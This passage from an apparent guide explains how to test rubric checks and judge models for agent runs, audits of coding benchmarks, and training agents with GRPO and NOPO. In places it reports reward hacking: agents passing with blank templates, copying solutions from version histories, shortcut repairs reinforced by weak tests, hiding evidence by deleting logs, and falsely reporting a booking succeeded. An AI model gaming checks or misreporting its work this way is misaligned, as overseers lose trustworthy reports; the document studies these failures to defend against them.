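$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{passed}}{\text{passed} + \text{failed}}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{passed} + \text{failed}}{\text{all checks}}.$$

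A score can be very misleading without its coverage. Suppose a repair of the nightly job passes five of its eight checks and fails one, and the judge cannot decide the other two. The score is 5/6, or 0.83, and the coverage is 6/8, or 0.75. If most of the log were missing and the judge could decide only one check, a pass on that check would give a perfect score with a coverage of 1/8, or 0.125.

Qin and colleagues tried counting every "cannot tell" as a failure across 3,811 runs. This widened the gap between the average scores of successful and unsuccessful runs from 0.338 to 0.445, but they kept their original rule because the wider gap came from treating missing evidence as proof of failure.

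Abstentions can also show that the judge needs different evidence. On a set of software repairs, the judge abstained on 42.1% of the checks. In 58 of 74 pairs, each with one successful and one unsuccessful repair, both repairs received the same score. The logs often didn't show whether the repaired program worked. A better judge reading the same logs would have the same problem, because someone would have to run the program to find out.

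Even with the option to abstain, a judge may pass a check that the evidence doesn't support. Qin and colleagues took 218 checks that the judge had passed and replaced the decisive evidence with a plausible but wrong value. The judge changed its verdict to "no" or "abstain" in 78.1% of cases and still passed the rest.

The verdict should be "cannot tell" when a record is missing and "fail" when a complete record shows that the agent skipped a step. If the shop's full log contains no lookup of the kettle's delivery date, the agent failed that check. If the log breaks off halfway through and no lookup appears before that point, the verdict is "cannot tell." A prohibition can pass only if the records cover every place where the violation could have happened. For example, a search of the shared folders can prove that the agent left a copy of the customer table there, but it can't rule out a copy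 on another machine.

How to handle an undecided check should depend on how the shop uses the verdict. Sauron marks a check as failed if its budget runs out before it reaches a decision, which is a sensible default for a gate but would discard good runs in a filter. If it's unclear whether a copy of the customer data remains, the engineer should investigate before installing the repair. If the only thing left unverified is the closing message's explanation, she can install the repair that night and ask about the cause in the morning.

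## Testing the checks before relying on them

The engineer has eight checks for the nightly job and has decided whether a program or a judge model applies each one. Before the shop trains an agent on the checks' verdicts or lets them block a repair, she needs to know how often those verdicts are wrong. She can find out with five tests, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

1. Apply the checks to a reference solution, meaning a repair that she knows is right. It should pass them all.
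2. Apply them to good repairs that used other methods. These should pass too.
3. Apply them to bad repairs that look plausible. Each should fail.
4. Change one thing in a good run so that one verdict should flip, and see whether it does.
5. Have engineers who haven't seen the checks judge a fresh sample of runs, and compare their verdicts with the rubric's.

### Reference solutions and planted faults

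Running the checks on a reference solution takes minutes and mostly catches faults in the software around the checks. Shi, Sharma and colleagues at Scale AI describe one such fault in *Who Grades the Graders?* (2026), where a judge model gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5 out of 1. The software that prepared the memo for the judge had extracted the text and tables but left out the charts. When the researchers added a model that could read images, the score rose to 0.98.

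A check can give the reference solution full marks and still miss a serious error. Shi and colleagues used coding models to write 603 checking programs for office work, and all 603 gave the reference answers full marks. They then changed the most important number in the finished work for 38 tasks, the kind of error that makes a financial report worthless. None of the 38 programs failed the altered work, and 25 gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the wrong number but averaged that result with everything else, so the total score fell by between 0.4% and 10.7%. Shi and colleagues recommend failing the whole task if any essential fact is wrong, and using an average to give partial credit for the rest.

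The nightly job has the same weakness. An agent that changes nothing and honestly reports that it found nothing would fail the two-hour limit but pass the other seven checks, so a plain average would give it 0.875. Shi and colleagues found that agents could score over 80% on some tasks by handing in a blank template or the original file. Missing the two-hour limit therefore has to be enough to fail the run.

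The engineer also needs bad runs that are harder to spot, and she can get them by setting up tasks where the obvious response is wrong. *From Evidence to Action* made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 tasks, and the three agents tested still went ahead with the action in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. Those runs are clearly bad because the agent could not have had the evidence. The slow jobs with a faulty network drive also give the engineer clear verdicts, because any run that offers a code change as the fix is wrong.

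### Changing one verdict at a time

Mehta and colleagues calibrate every check before using it. The expert who wrote the check grades a reference response by hand and compares her verdict with the judge model's. If the verdicts differ, she looks for an ambiguity in the check's wording and revises the wording. Once they agree, she edits the response to reverse the correct verdict and confirms that the judge's verdict changes too. The edit is necessary because a judge that passes everything would also agree with her about a good response.

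The engineer can do the same with a good repair of the nightly job.

| Change to the run | Check that should now fail |
|---|---|
| Add a second code change that the agent never tested or investigated | The agent had evidence for each change |
| Alter one sales total in a rebuilt table by a dollar | The tables have the same contents |
| Put a copy of the customer table in a temporary folder | No copy of customer data remains |
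| Have the closing message blame the tills, which the log never mentions | The log supports the closing message |

The other seven verdicts should stay the same after each change. If another one flips, the two checks may overlap, or the judge may be reacting to a general impression of the run. She should also try harmless edits, such as rewording the closing message without changing its meaning. None of the verdicts should change in response to these edits.

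Judge models can also give different verdicts on the same work. Shi and colleagues gave their judge three copies of the same work, and it scored them 0, 0.125 and 0.175. The engineer should therefore have the judge score the unedited run several times before she attributes a changed verdict to her edit.

The loop tests whether the judge applies a check the way its author does, but it can't show that the author is wrong, because it uses her grade as the standard.

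### Two error rates

To find her own mistakes, the engineer needs verdicts from people who haven't seen the checks. Someone who has read the list will look for the things on it, and is less likely to notice what it leaves out. Two people should judge each run and settle their differences first, or their mistakes will count as the rubric's. The results give two error rates:

$$\text{false rejection rate} = \frac{\text{good runs that the rubric fails}}{\text{all good runs}},$$

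$$\text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{bad runs that the rubric passes}}{\text{all bad runs}}.$$

She should report runs that end in "cannot tell" separately, since they are neither.

In an invented example, engineers from another team judge attempts at the nightly job until they have 20 good runs and 20 bad ones. The rubric fails 8 of the good runs. The check on table contents fails five of them, the evidence requirement fails three, and the check on the closing message fails one. (That makes nine because one run fails both of the first two.)

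The check on table contents causes the most false rejections, so she starts there. The program that applies it compares the tables row by row, but all five repairs made the database use an index, which returned the same rows in a different order. The order doesn't matter because the morning reports sort the rows, so she has the program sort both tables before it compares them.

| Version of the rubric | Good runs rejected | Bad runs accepted |
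|---|---|---|
| First version | 8 of 20 (40%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Ignores the order of rows | 4 of 20 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Also searches temporary folders for customer data | 4 of 20 (20%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Also accepts old timing logs as evidence | 1 of 20 (5%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

After the first repair, only four of the five wrongly rejected runs pass, because the fifth still fails the evidence requirement. A bad run now passes too. Its agent had left customer data in a temporary folder that the check for copies didn't cover, and the rubric had been rejecting the run only because of its row order. This is why she has to retest the bad attempts after she loosens a check. She then extends the check for copies to temporary folders and rewords the evidence requirement so that the judge accepts timing logs from before the run.

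The figures in the last row are too optimistic because she repaired the checks using the same 40 runs. She needs a new sample to get reliable figures.

### How much twenty runs can show

Suppose the new sample has 20 good runs and the rubric passes all of them. If its true false rejection rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{20}$. Setting that to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139.$$

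With 95% confidence, she can say only that the false-rejection rate is below about 14%. If the checks reject none of $n$ good runs, the upper limit on that rate is roughly $3/n$, so she needs about 60 good runs to lower the limit to 5% and 300 to lower it to 1%.

Since false rejections accumulate across checks, even very low rates matter in a long rubric. If each of 20 checks wrongly fails 2% of good runs, independently of the others, the share of good runs the rubric rejects is

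$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33.$$

She would need about 150 good runs to show that one check rejects less than 2% of good work, which is more than she can collect for every check. But 20 are enough to notice that the whole rubric rejects a third of good work. It would reject six or seven of them on average, and the chance that it would reject none is about 1 in 3,000. The rejections would come from many different checks, though, so each one would look like an accident. In that case the best repair is probably to drop the checks that prevent the least harm.

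The calculation assumes that the checks make their mistakes independently. If they all wrongly flag the same few unusual runs, the total could be as low as 2%, and those runs probably share a method that the expert didn't think of.

### An audit of evidence requirements

*From Evidence to Action* shows how to test a harder kind of check, which covers what an agent knew before it acted. Its benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 tasks in six fields, including customer service, healthcare operations and smart-home control. In a typical task, the agent has to refund a duplicate charge, but it must first establish that this particular charge is a duplicate, that the company can refund it, and how much it was. A program tracks which facts each tool result established and which record they describe. Reading that one charge was $49.99 doesn't support refunding a different charge, even if the amounts match.

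Ten combinations of a model and its surrounding software attempted the tasks, and the best completed 67.2%. In tasks that called for a single action, agents attempted it before finishing the required investigation in 37% to 67% of the runs where they attempted it at all. These figures are evidence of carelessness only if the investigation the benchmark required was necessary.

The researchers drew 120 tasks, four from each combination of field and task type, and gave each to two annotators with relevant expertise. Without seeing the benchmark's requirements or verdicts, the annotators wrote down what they thought an agent needed to know before acting and judged whether the recorded observations established it. They then compared their lists with the official one, looking for missing requirements, unnecessary ones and other valid ways to get the evidence.

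| Question | Judgements | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the evidence support the action? | 120 | 95.83% | 0.87 |
| Was this requirement necessary? | 813 | 93.36% | 0.81 |
| Had the observations established it? | 813 | 86.72% | 0.74 |

These figures describe agreement before a third annotator settled the differences. Annotators agreed more often about what information an agent needed than about whether it had that information. They read the same record differently in roughly one case in eight, and those cases would probably also be hard for a judge model applying an evidence requirement.

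The researchers also audited 300 actions from real runs. Their program had accepted 150 of these as properly supported and rejected 150. Reviewers looked only at what the agent had seen before it acted, and found errors in 3 of the acceptances (2.0%, 95% confidence interval 0.7% to 5.7%) and 2 of the rejections (1.3%, 95% confidence interval 0.4% to 4.7%).

The paper calls these false acceptances and false rejections, but they are shares of the program's verdicts, while the engineer's rates are shares of the good and bad runs. Converting one to the other depends on how often the program accepts an action. If it accepts half of all actions, it rejects about 1.3% of the good ones. If it accepts only one in ten, the same audit result means it rejects about 11% of the good ones, because it rejects more actions overall and fewer of the actions are good.

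The researchers also edited recorded runs, much as Mehta and colleagues edit responses. In 50 runs, they replaced valid evidence with evidence that was out of date or about the wrong record, and the program rejected all 50. It accepted all 395 runs with an added unnecessary lookup and all 132 with two independent actions swapped. After the researchers corrected the program's date handling, it also accepted all 89 runs in which the same fact came from a different tool.

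The error rates are low enough to support the finding that agents often act too early. The main weakness is that the annotators and reviewers belonged to the research team. They worked without seeing the requirements, but they probably shared their colleagues' idea of what counts as evidence, and outsiders might have disagreed more.

### Coding tests that rejected correct code

Coding benchmarks have had more scrutiny than almost any other set of checks, and the results are much worse. SWE-bench Verified consists of the 500 tasks that OpenAI kept in 2024 after engineers screened SWE-bench for faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found.

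The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the code. In 18.8%, they required features that the task description didn't mention, and another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

In one task, the agent had to make a diagram tool read type hints, notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct repair that uses any other name crashes before the tests begin. Another task came from a change that fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The tests cover all three faults although the description covers only one, so models often made the repair they were asked for and failed.

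OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty ones among them make up about 16% of all 500 tasks. Selecting tasks this way efficiently finds tests that reject good work, because these show up as repeated failures. But it will miss most tests that accept bad work, because those show up as successes.

Overly strict tests also distort comparisons between agents. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` setting that the task description doesn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. A model trained on the original repair could pass such a test where an equally capable model without that training would fail.

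OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and audited it as well in July 2026. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks judged broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming an opinion before they saw the automated analysis, and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

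OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The true figure could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports one person's separate audit of the whole set. The auditor considered 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because the instructions were ambiguous or the tests too narrow. That roughly matches OpenAI's figures when tasks with weak tests are excluded.

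The engineers named weak tests, which accept incomplete repairs, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. The other faults the engineers found, in 24.7% of tasks, mostly make a task unfairly hard. Yet the best model failed only 19.7% of tasks, so it must have passed at least 5% of the benchmark despite these other faults. It may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the original code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* says that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

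*SWE-ABS* (2026) measures the problem of weak tests more directly. It strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the average share of tasks agents solved fell by 14.56 percentage points. The top agent dropped to fifth. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the share fell by 16.46 points. Some of the new tests may themselves be too strict, which would exaggerate these drops. Still, a benchmark can clearly both reject good repairs and accept bad ones.

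Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, which maintains SWE-Bench Pro, replied in September 2026 with a revised version, SWE-Bench Pro V2. Scale Labs says V2 is cleaner and harder to game. It accepts that benchmarks built from public bug reports have real limitations, but sees that as a reason to keep improving SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI would prefer new benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose. Revising the existing tests is reasonable, but only an audit of V2 could show whether the revision worked.

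### Which error costs more

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, argue that false acceptances matter more than false rejections. They reason that a false acceptance can put a broken agent into use, while a false rejection only requires another attempt. They had a small language model revise a general rubric whenever the rubric's verdicts disagreed with the known outcomes of 85 customer-service runs. They then tested the original and revised rubrics on 62 new runs, 10 of which were good.

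| Rubric | Good runs rejected | Bad runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| General | 8 of 10 | 9 of 52 (17.3%) |
| Revised | 8 of 10 | 6 of 52 (11.5%) |

This is a third fewer false acceptances, although the paper describes it as roughly half as many. The overall difference between the rubrics could easily be chance (p = 0.248). In one of the three runs that made the difference, the booking tool reported that the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded, and the judge with the general rubric accepted the agent's claim.

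The results are also a good reason not to look at false acceptances alone. Only two of the eight runs that the revised rubric accepts are good, so somebody who kept retrying until a run passed would get a bad one three times out of four. A judge that rejected everything would have no false acceptances and would agree with the true outcome in 84% of these runs.

When people use checks to select finished runs, the quantity they care about is the share of accepted runs that are good. If $g$ is the share of all runs that are good, $r$ the false rejection rate and $a$ the false acceptance rate, it is

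$$\frac{g(1-r)}{g(1-r) + (1-g)a}.$$

With the engineer's final figures, $r = 0.05$ and $a = 0.15$, 86% of accepted runs are good if half of all runs are good, but only 41% are if one in ten is. In the second case, removing every false rejection would raise the share to just 43%, while halving the false acceptances would raise it to 58%. For selection, she should therefore work on false acceptances first, especially if good runs are rare. It is still worth checking whether the runs she rejects share a method, because a filter can remove that method from the training examples altogether.

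In training, it matters which runs the errors affect as well as how many. The row-order fault made the check reject every repair that used an index, so an agent trained on those verdicts would learn to avoid indexes. The same number of false rejections spread evenly over all methods would mostly slow learning. False acceptances are dangerous because, as Mehta and colleagues warn, training is good at finding and exploiting errors in the reward. A loophole that appears in 1 run in 100 before training may therefore become the agent's usual method. The false acceptance rate from the engineer's sample can't predict this, since it was measured on an agent that hadn't yet had a reason to look for loopholes.

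At run time, the harm from a check's mistake depends on whether someone can undo it. If a gate wrongly lets an agent overwrite the live sales records, the shop may lose them, whereas a false alarm only delays the work until an engineer lifts the block, so quite a few false alarms are acceptable there. An unclear closing message does little harm, so a warning is enough. A gate that tests every step also needs a much lower false rejection rate than a check that runs once at the end. If it wrongly blocks 1% of sound steps, independently, a sound run of 40 steps has about a one in three chance of being stopped at least once.

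## Training an agent on check results

The engineer has measured how often her eight checks are wrong, and the shop now wants to train an agent on their results. Training needs a single number as the reward for each run, so someone has to decide how to combine the eight results.

### Turning verdicts into a reward

Let $c_j$ be 1 if a run passes check $j$ and 0 if it fails. The strictest reward requires a run to pass all $k$ checks:

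$$r_{\text{all}} = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_k.$$

Rewarding an agent only when it passes every check encourages complete work, because the agent gets no reward for finishing most of the job. But a repair that narrowly misses one check gets the same zero as one that wipes the sales table, so the agent can't learn from near misses.

A weighted fraction gives partial credit. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use

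$$r_{\text{frac}} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of check $j$. A language model wrote their rubrics, which cover medical and scientific questions, and labelled each check. Essential checks have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. "Pitfall" checks, which a response passes by avoiding a common mistake, have a weight of 0.9. This reward encourages steady progress, but it also lets an agent make up for a serious failure by passing several easy checks.

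In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI divide the checks into a required set $R$, a bonus set $B$ and a penalty set $P$:

$$r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j \in R} c_j + \alpha\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} c_j - \beta\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j \in P} (1-c_j).$$

A bonus check raises the reward if the agent passes it, and a penalty check lowers the reward if the agent fails it. Otherwise, neither changes the reward. Penalty checks therefore suit prohibitions, which an agent can satisfy by doing nothing.

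Four of the engineer's eight checks are prohibitions. The table shows what three runs would earn if she treated those four as penalty checks and the other four as required checks.

| Run | All checks | Equal weights | Penalties, $\beta = 1$ | Penalties, $\beta = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good repair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Good repair that leaves a copy of customer data | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0 |
| No change to the job | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

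With equal weights, the agent has no reason to prefer a leaky repair to doing nothing, or the reverse. Raising $\beta$ to 4 penalizes the leak heavily, but an agent that sometimes leaks data may then learn that doing nothing is safer. The engineer can prevent this by giving no credit for the required checks unless the run meets the two-hour limit. Doing nothing then scores zero, and a leaky repair scores less than that if $\beta$ is above 4. She also has to adjust $\beta$ whenever she adds a prohibition, because the formula averages the penalties and a fifth prohibition would reduce the penalty for breaking each of the others.

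There is little evidence about how well bonuses and penalties work. Surge AI set both to zero when it trained a model on ComplexConstraints, so the reward was the fraction of checks passed.

Gunjal and colleagues tested the effect of weights and pitfalls (checks for common mistakes) using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A model trained on the full rubrics scored 37.2%. Removing the labels that mark some checks as more important raised the score to 38.8%, while removing only the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Keeping only the essential checks lowered it to 34.9%. Covering more requirements therefore seems to have mattered more than weighting them. The researchers suggest that the pitfalls may have been poor, since predicting common mistakes takes experience.

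Another approach was to show the judge model the whole rubric and ask for a single score from 1 to 10. This did best overall, beating a judge with no rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench. But nobody can trace a low score to a particular check.

Leaving undecided checks out of the fraction is reasonable for measuring an agent, but in training it can reward the agent for hiding evidence. A run that passes five checks and fails one scores 0.83, but it would score 1 if the agent made the failed check undecidable, for instance by deleting a log. It is safer to count an undecided check as failed if the agent caused the gap in the evidence, and to discard the run if the logging system did.

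### How GRPO learns from a group of runs

A language model writes a run one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and training changes these probabilities. Most studies in this section use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. A "policy" is the agent's way of choosing what to do next, here the model itself.

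1. The agent attempts the same task $G$ times. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
2. The checks give each run $i$ a reward $r_i$.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward $\bar{r}$ from each run's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$. The result is the run's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}.$$

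4. The program makes every token in a run with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in a run with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage produces a larger change.
5. Two limits keep the model from changing too quickly. One removes the incentive to move a token's probability by more than about 20% in one update, and the other penalises the model for drifting far from its original behaviour.

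Older methods train a second model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory.

All the tokens in a run share one advantage, so training on a good repair also makes any pointless detour in it more likely. With enough runs this tends to even out, because pointless detours also appear in bad repairs, where training makes them less likely.

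Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference in reward into a large advantage. Suppose seven runs earn 0.875 and the eighth earns 1. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had earned 1 and the others nothing. Small errors by the judge model therefore matter most when the runs are nearly equal. If eight repairs are equally good and the judge wrongly fails one of them on one check, that repair gets −2.65.

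If all the runs earn the same reward, the group teaches the agent nothing. For an all-or-nothing reward and an agent that passes with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that passes 10% of the time. If the agent runs each task eight times, 43% of these groups of runs are useless for training because every run fails. At a pass rate of 1%, 92% are useless, so the agent learns least from the tasks it most needs to improve on. Partial credit helps because failed runs often fail different numbers of checks and so receive different scores. Surge AI's experts also test their tasks on strong models and adjust the difficulty so that the models succeed only some of the time.

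### Two wrong runs out of three

In an invented example, an agent attempts the nightly job eight times, and each attempt that passes every check earns a reward of 1. Three attempts pass. One repairs the date condition, and the other two make the job faster by skipping sales that shops upload a day late. Those two pass because the test uses a day with no late uploads, so the rebuilt tables match the old ones.

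The average reward is $3/8 = 0.375$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{3/8 \times 5/8} \approx 0.484$, so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1 - 0.375}{0.484} \approx +1.29, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = \frac{0 - 0.375}{0.484} \approx -0.77.$$

GRPO reinforces the two wrong repairs as strongly as the right one, so two thirds of the reinforcement goes to a shortcut that will corrupt the reports the next time a shop is late. The shortcut will then appear more often in the next group of runs and receive more reinforcement.

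If the test day had included a few late uploads, only the right repair would have passed. Its advantage would have doubled to +2.65. The two shortcuts would each have had an advantage of −0.38, so training would have discouraged them instead of reinforcing them.

### Learning only from failures

The engineer can't foresee every shortcut, so some wrong runs will always pass. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) suggests a method, NOPO, that trains only on the runs that fail, because only a failure is conclusive when every check is a necessary condition.

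For a failing run $y$, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the current model would produce it, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the probability that the original model would have. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

$$\ell(y) = \frac{2}{b}\log\left(1 + e^{b\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Making the run less likely reduces the loss. The strength of this push is $2/(1+e^{-b\Delta})$, which is 1 at the start and shrinks as the run becomes less likely. The researchers set $b$ to 0.1, so the push falls to half strength once the run is about 59,000 times less likely than it was at the start. In a run of 1,000 tokens, that takes an average drop of only 1.1% in the probability of each token. The push fades so that training doesn't keep suppressing behaviour the model has largely stopped producing.

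NOPO also weights each group by the share of its runs that pass. If $c$ of the $G$ runs pass, the group's loss is

$$L = \frac{c}{G} \cdot \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i\,\text{fails}} \ell(y_i).$$

Three of the eight attempts at the nightly job passed, so the group weight is 3/8. NOPO makes the five failing runs less likely and does nothing directly to the three that passed. If all eight had failed, the weight would be zero, because making a model less likely to do one thing makes it more likely to do something else, and a group with no passing runs doesn't show what that should be.

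NOPO no longer reinforces the shortcut directly, but it doesn't discourage the shortcut either. When failing runs lose probability, the shortcut and the right repair can both gain some of it. Only a check that catches the shortcut can eliminate it.

Xu and colleagues tested NOPO on programming, logic and mathematics problems, using models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on incomplete checks, then scored them with fuller tests or known answers. The score was the share of problems a model solved in at least one of 16 attempts. Each range below covers the two models.

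| Problems | Check used in training | Passing answers that were wrong | Wrong answers the check caught | NOPO's lead over GRPO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | A few sample tests | 20–21% | 91% | 5.5 to 6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | A few sample tests | 24–26% | 88–89% | 3.4 to 5.7 |
| TACO (programming) | A few sample tests | 65–67% | 83–88% | 3.0 to 3.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Format and permitted values | 73–78% | 35–56% | 5.0 to 5.6 |
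| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model looks for errors | 44–46% | 9–13% | −0.5 to 0.9 |

So the invented example, where two of the three passing runs are wrong, is realistic for some kinds of problem. Averaged over all five sets, NOPO scored 52.9% with the smaller model and 52.1% with the larger, compared with 48.9% and 48.3% for GRPO. NOPO had almost no advantage in mathematics, where the check caught too few errors to leave much to learn from. A compromise, which keeps the passing runs but gives them a tenth of the weight, scored between the two methods (50.7% and 48.8%).

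GRPO was better when the model had only one attempt. On CodeContests, the smaller model solved 37.2% of problems in one attempt after GRPO and 26.9% after NOPO. With 512 attempts, it solved 67.0% after NOPO but only 48.5% after GRPO, which was less than the untrained model's 51.1%. GRPO seems to make a model rely on fewer approaches, while NOPO preserves more variety. The shop can benefit from that variety only if it can tell which attempt is right. The researchers could tell because they had the full tests, but a shop with tests that good would train on them.

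The main results also come from problems the models had trained on, although training used only the incomplete checks. The researchers trained the smaller model on CodeContests and tested it on three other sets of programming problems, where it averaged 29.5% with NOPO, 23.3% with GRPO and 23.7% before training. Among CodeContests answers that passed the checks, the share that were wrong fell from 20.7% to 16.6% with NOPO and rose with GRPO, as expected from the argument about shortcuts. Long training on failures with NOPO can make a model's output increasingly random, so the researchers kept the last version from before that happened.

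### Measuring whether the failures are real

NOPO depends on the failures being genuine. Failures on the programming problems are genuine because a correct program must give the right output on every sample test. The same is true of ZebraLogic puzzles, whose solutions must use the required format and the permitted values. Tests offer this guarantee only if they match the task, and the tests in SWE-bench Verified often did not. The mathematics check had no such guarantee because it used a language model, which can reject a correct proof. The researchers therefore compared its rejections with the known answers and found that 95.8% to 97.4% were right.

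An expert's belief that a condition is necessary needs the same kind of test. The engineer trusted both her profiler check and her row-by-row table comparison, but each would have rejected good repairs. Training with NOPO would have taught the agent to avoid those repairs.

Low error rates are not enough, because what matters here is the share of rejected runs that are really bad. If $g$ is the share of all runs that are good, $f$ the false rejection rate and $a$ the false acceptance rate, it is

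$$\frac{(1-g)(1-a)}{(1-g)(1-a) + g f}.$$

The table applies this to the first and last versions of the engineer's rubric. Both accept 15% of bad runs, but the first rejects 40% of good runs and the last rejects only 5%.

| Share of runs that are good | Rejections that are right, first version | Rejections that are right, last version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 99% |
| 50% | 68% | 94% |
| 80% | 35% | 81% |

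As the agent improves, a larger share of the rejections are mistakes, even if the checks stay the same, because there are fewer bad runs to reject. At the start of training, a rubric that rejects 40% of good work can look as reliable as the mathematics check. Once 80% of runs are good, about two thirds of the rubric's rejections are mistakes.

The engineer should therefore recheck how often rejections are wrong at intervals during training. Colleagues who haven't seen the verdicts can judge a sample of rejected runs. If all 60 rejections in a sample are right, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of rejections are wrong at that point. She should also record which check each run failed. If rejections for changing the live database are reliable and rejections for lack of evidence aren't, she can train on the first kind and send the second to a person.

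### Results from training agents

CoreCraft is the largest of the experiments on agents. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a simulated computer parts retailer with 23 tools for working with more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and policies. Experts wrote the tasks and the rubrics. A typical check is whether the answer points out that a customer's power supply is too weak for their graphics card.

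The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 of these tasks. They used GRPO with 16 runs per task and went through the tasks once. The reward was the fraction of checks passed, and the judge model assessed only the agent's final answer. They then tested the agent on 150 unseen tasks, where it had to pass every check, and on benchmarks from other developers.

| Test | Before training | After training |
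|---|---|---|
| Unseen CoreCraft tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| Calling several tools at once (BFCL Parallel) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Retail customer service (successor to tau-bench) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Long tasks in 32 applications (Toolathlon) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The Toolathlon result is the most relevant to work without an established workflow. Its 108 tasks include data analysis and managing servers, which have little to do with selling computer parts. The agent also became more reliable, solving 19 tasks in all three attempts, up from 10.

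Mehta and colleagues report that the trained agent worked in a more sensible order, for example by finding which parts were incompatible before recommending replacements. The reward depended only on the final answer, so checks on results can apparently improve the order in which an agent works without prescribing one. However, the researchers noticed this by reading selected pairs of runs, and they don't say how common the change was.

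*Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment at Scale AI, which trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,000 tasks involving calendars, email, databases and other tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each run, and the reward was the fraction of essential checks passed. On MCP Atlas, a benchmark of similar tasks, the share of runs that satisfied at least half of the rubric rose from 15.8% to 31.9%, and the share that satisfied at least three quarters rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. The model also learned when to stop, whereas before training it often kept going until it reached the step limit.

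Dumitru and colleagues' rubrics mix checks on results with checks on whether the agent called the right tools. They argue that rewarding only the result would give no signal on the 85% or more of runs that don't fully solve the task, while rewarding only the tool calls would teach the agent to make those calls without trying to solve the task. That is a fair argument for partial credit, but checks on intermediate facts could provide that credit without naming any tools.

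One of their sample runs shows how crude partial credit can be. The agent had to compare numbers of billing complaints, trace the author of a comment and report customer satisfaction. It traced the author correctly, but it looked for the satisfaction figures in a tool for share prices and wrongly reported that billing complaints had fallen by 100%. If the other runs in the group scored lower, GRPO would reinforce all 14 tool calls in this run, including the searches for share prices.

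Neither experiment compared its reward with any other. CoreCraft compares a trained model with an untrained one, so the improvement could come from the expert rubrics, the realistic tasks or practice with tools. Mehta and colleagues list tests with simpler rubrics and artificial tasks as future work. Scale's experiment has the same limitation, and its researchers don't say who wrote the rubrics.

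Bansal and colleagues, who work at the investment company Vanguard, did compare rewards. Their agent rewrites a user's question as a search query. An expert graded about 100 rewrites and explained each grade, and the researchers turned the explanations into four criteria with these weights:

- keeping the user's meaning (0.35)
- keeping the important names and dates (0.25)
- being specific (0.25)
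- being a clean, single-line query (0.15)

A judge model scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. The reward combines the weighted total of these scores with an automatic score for the documents that the query finds.

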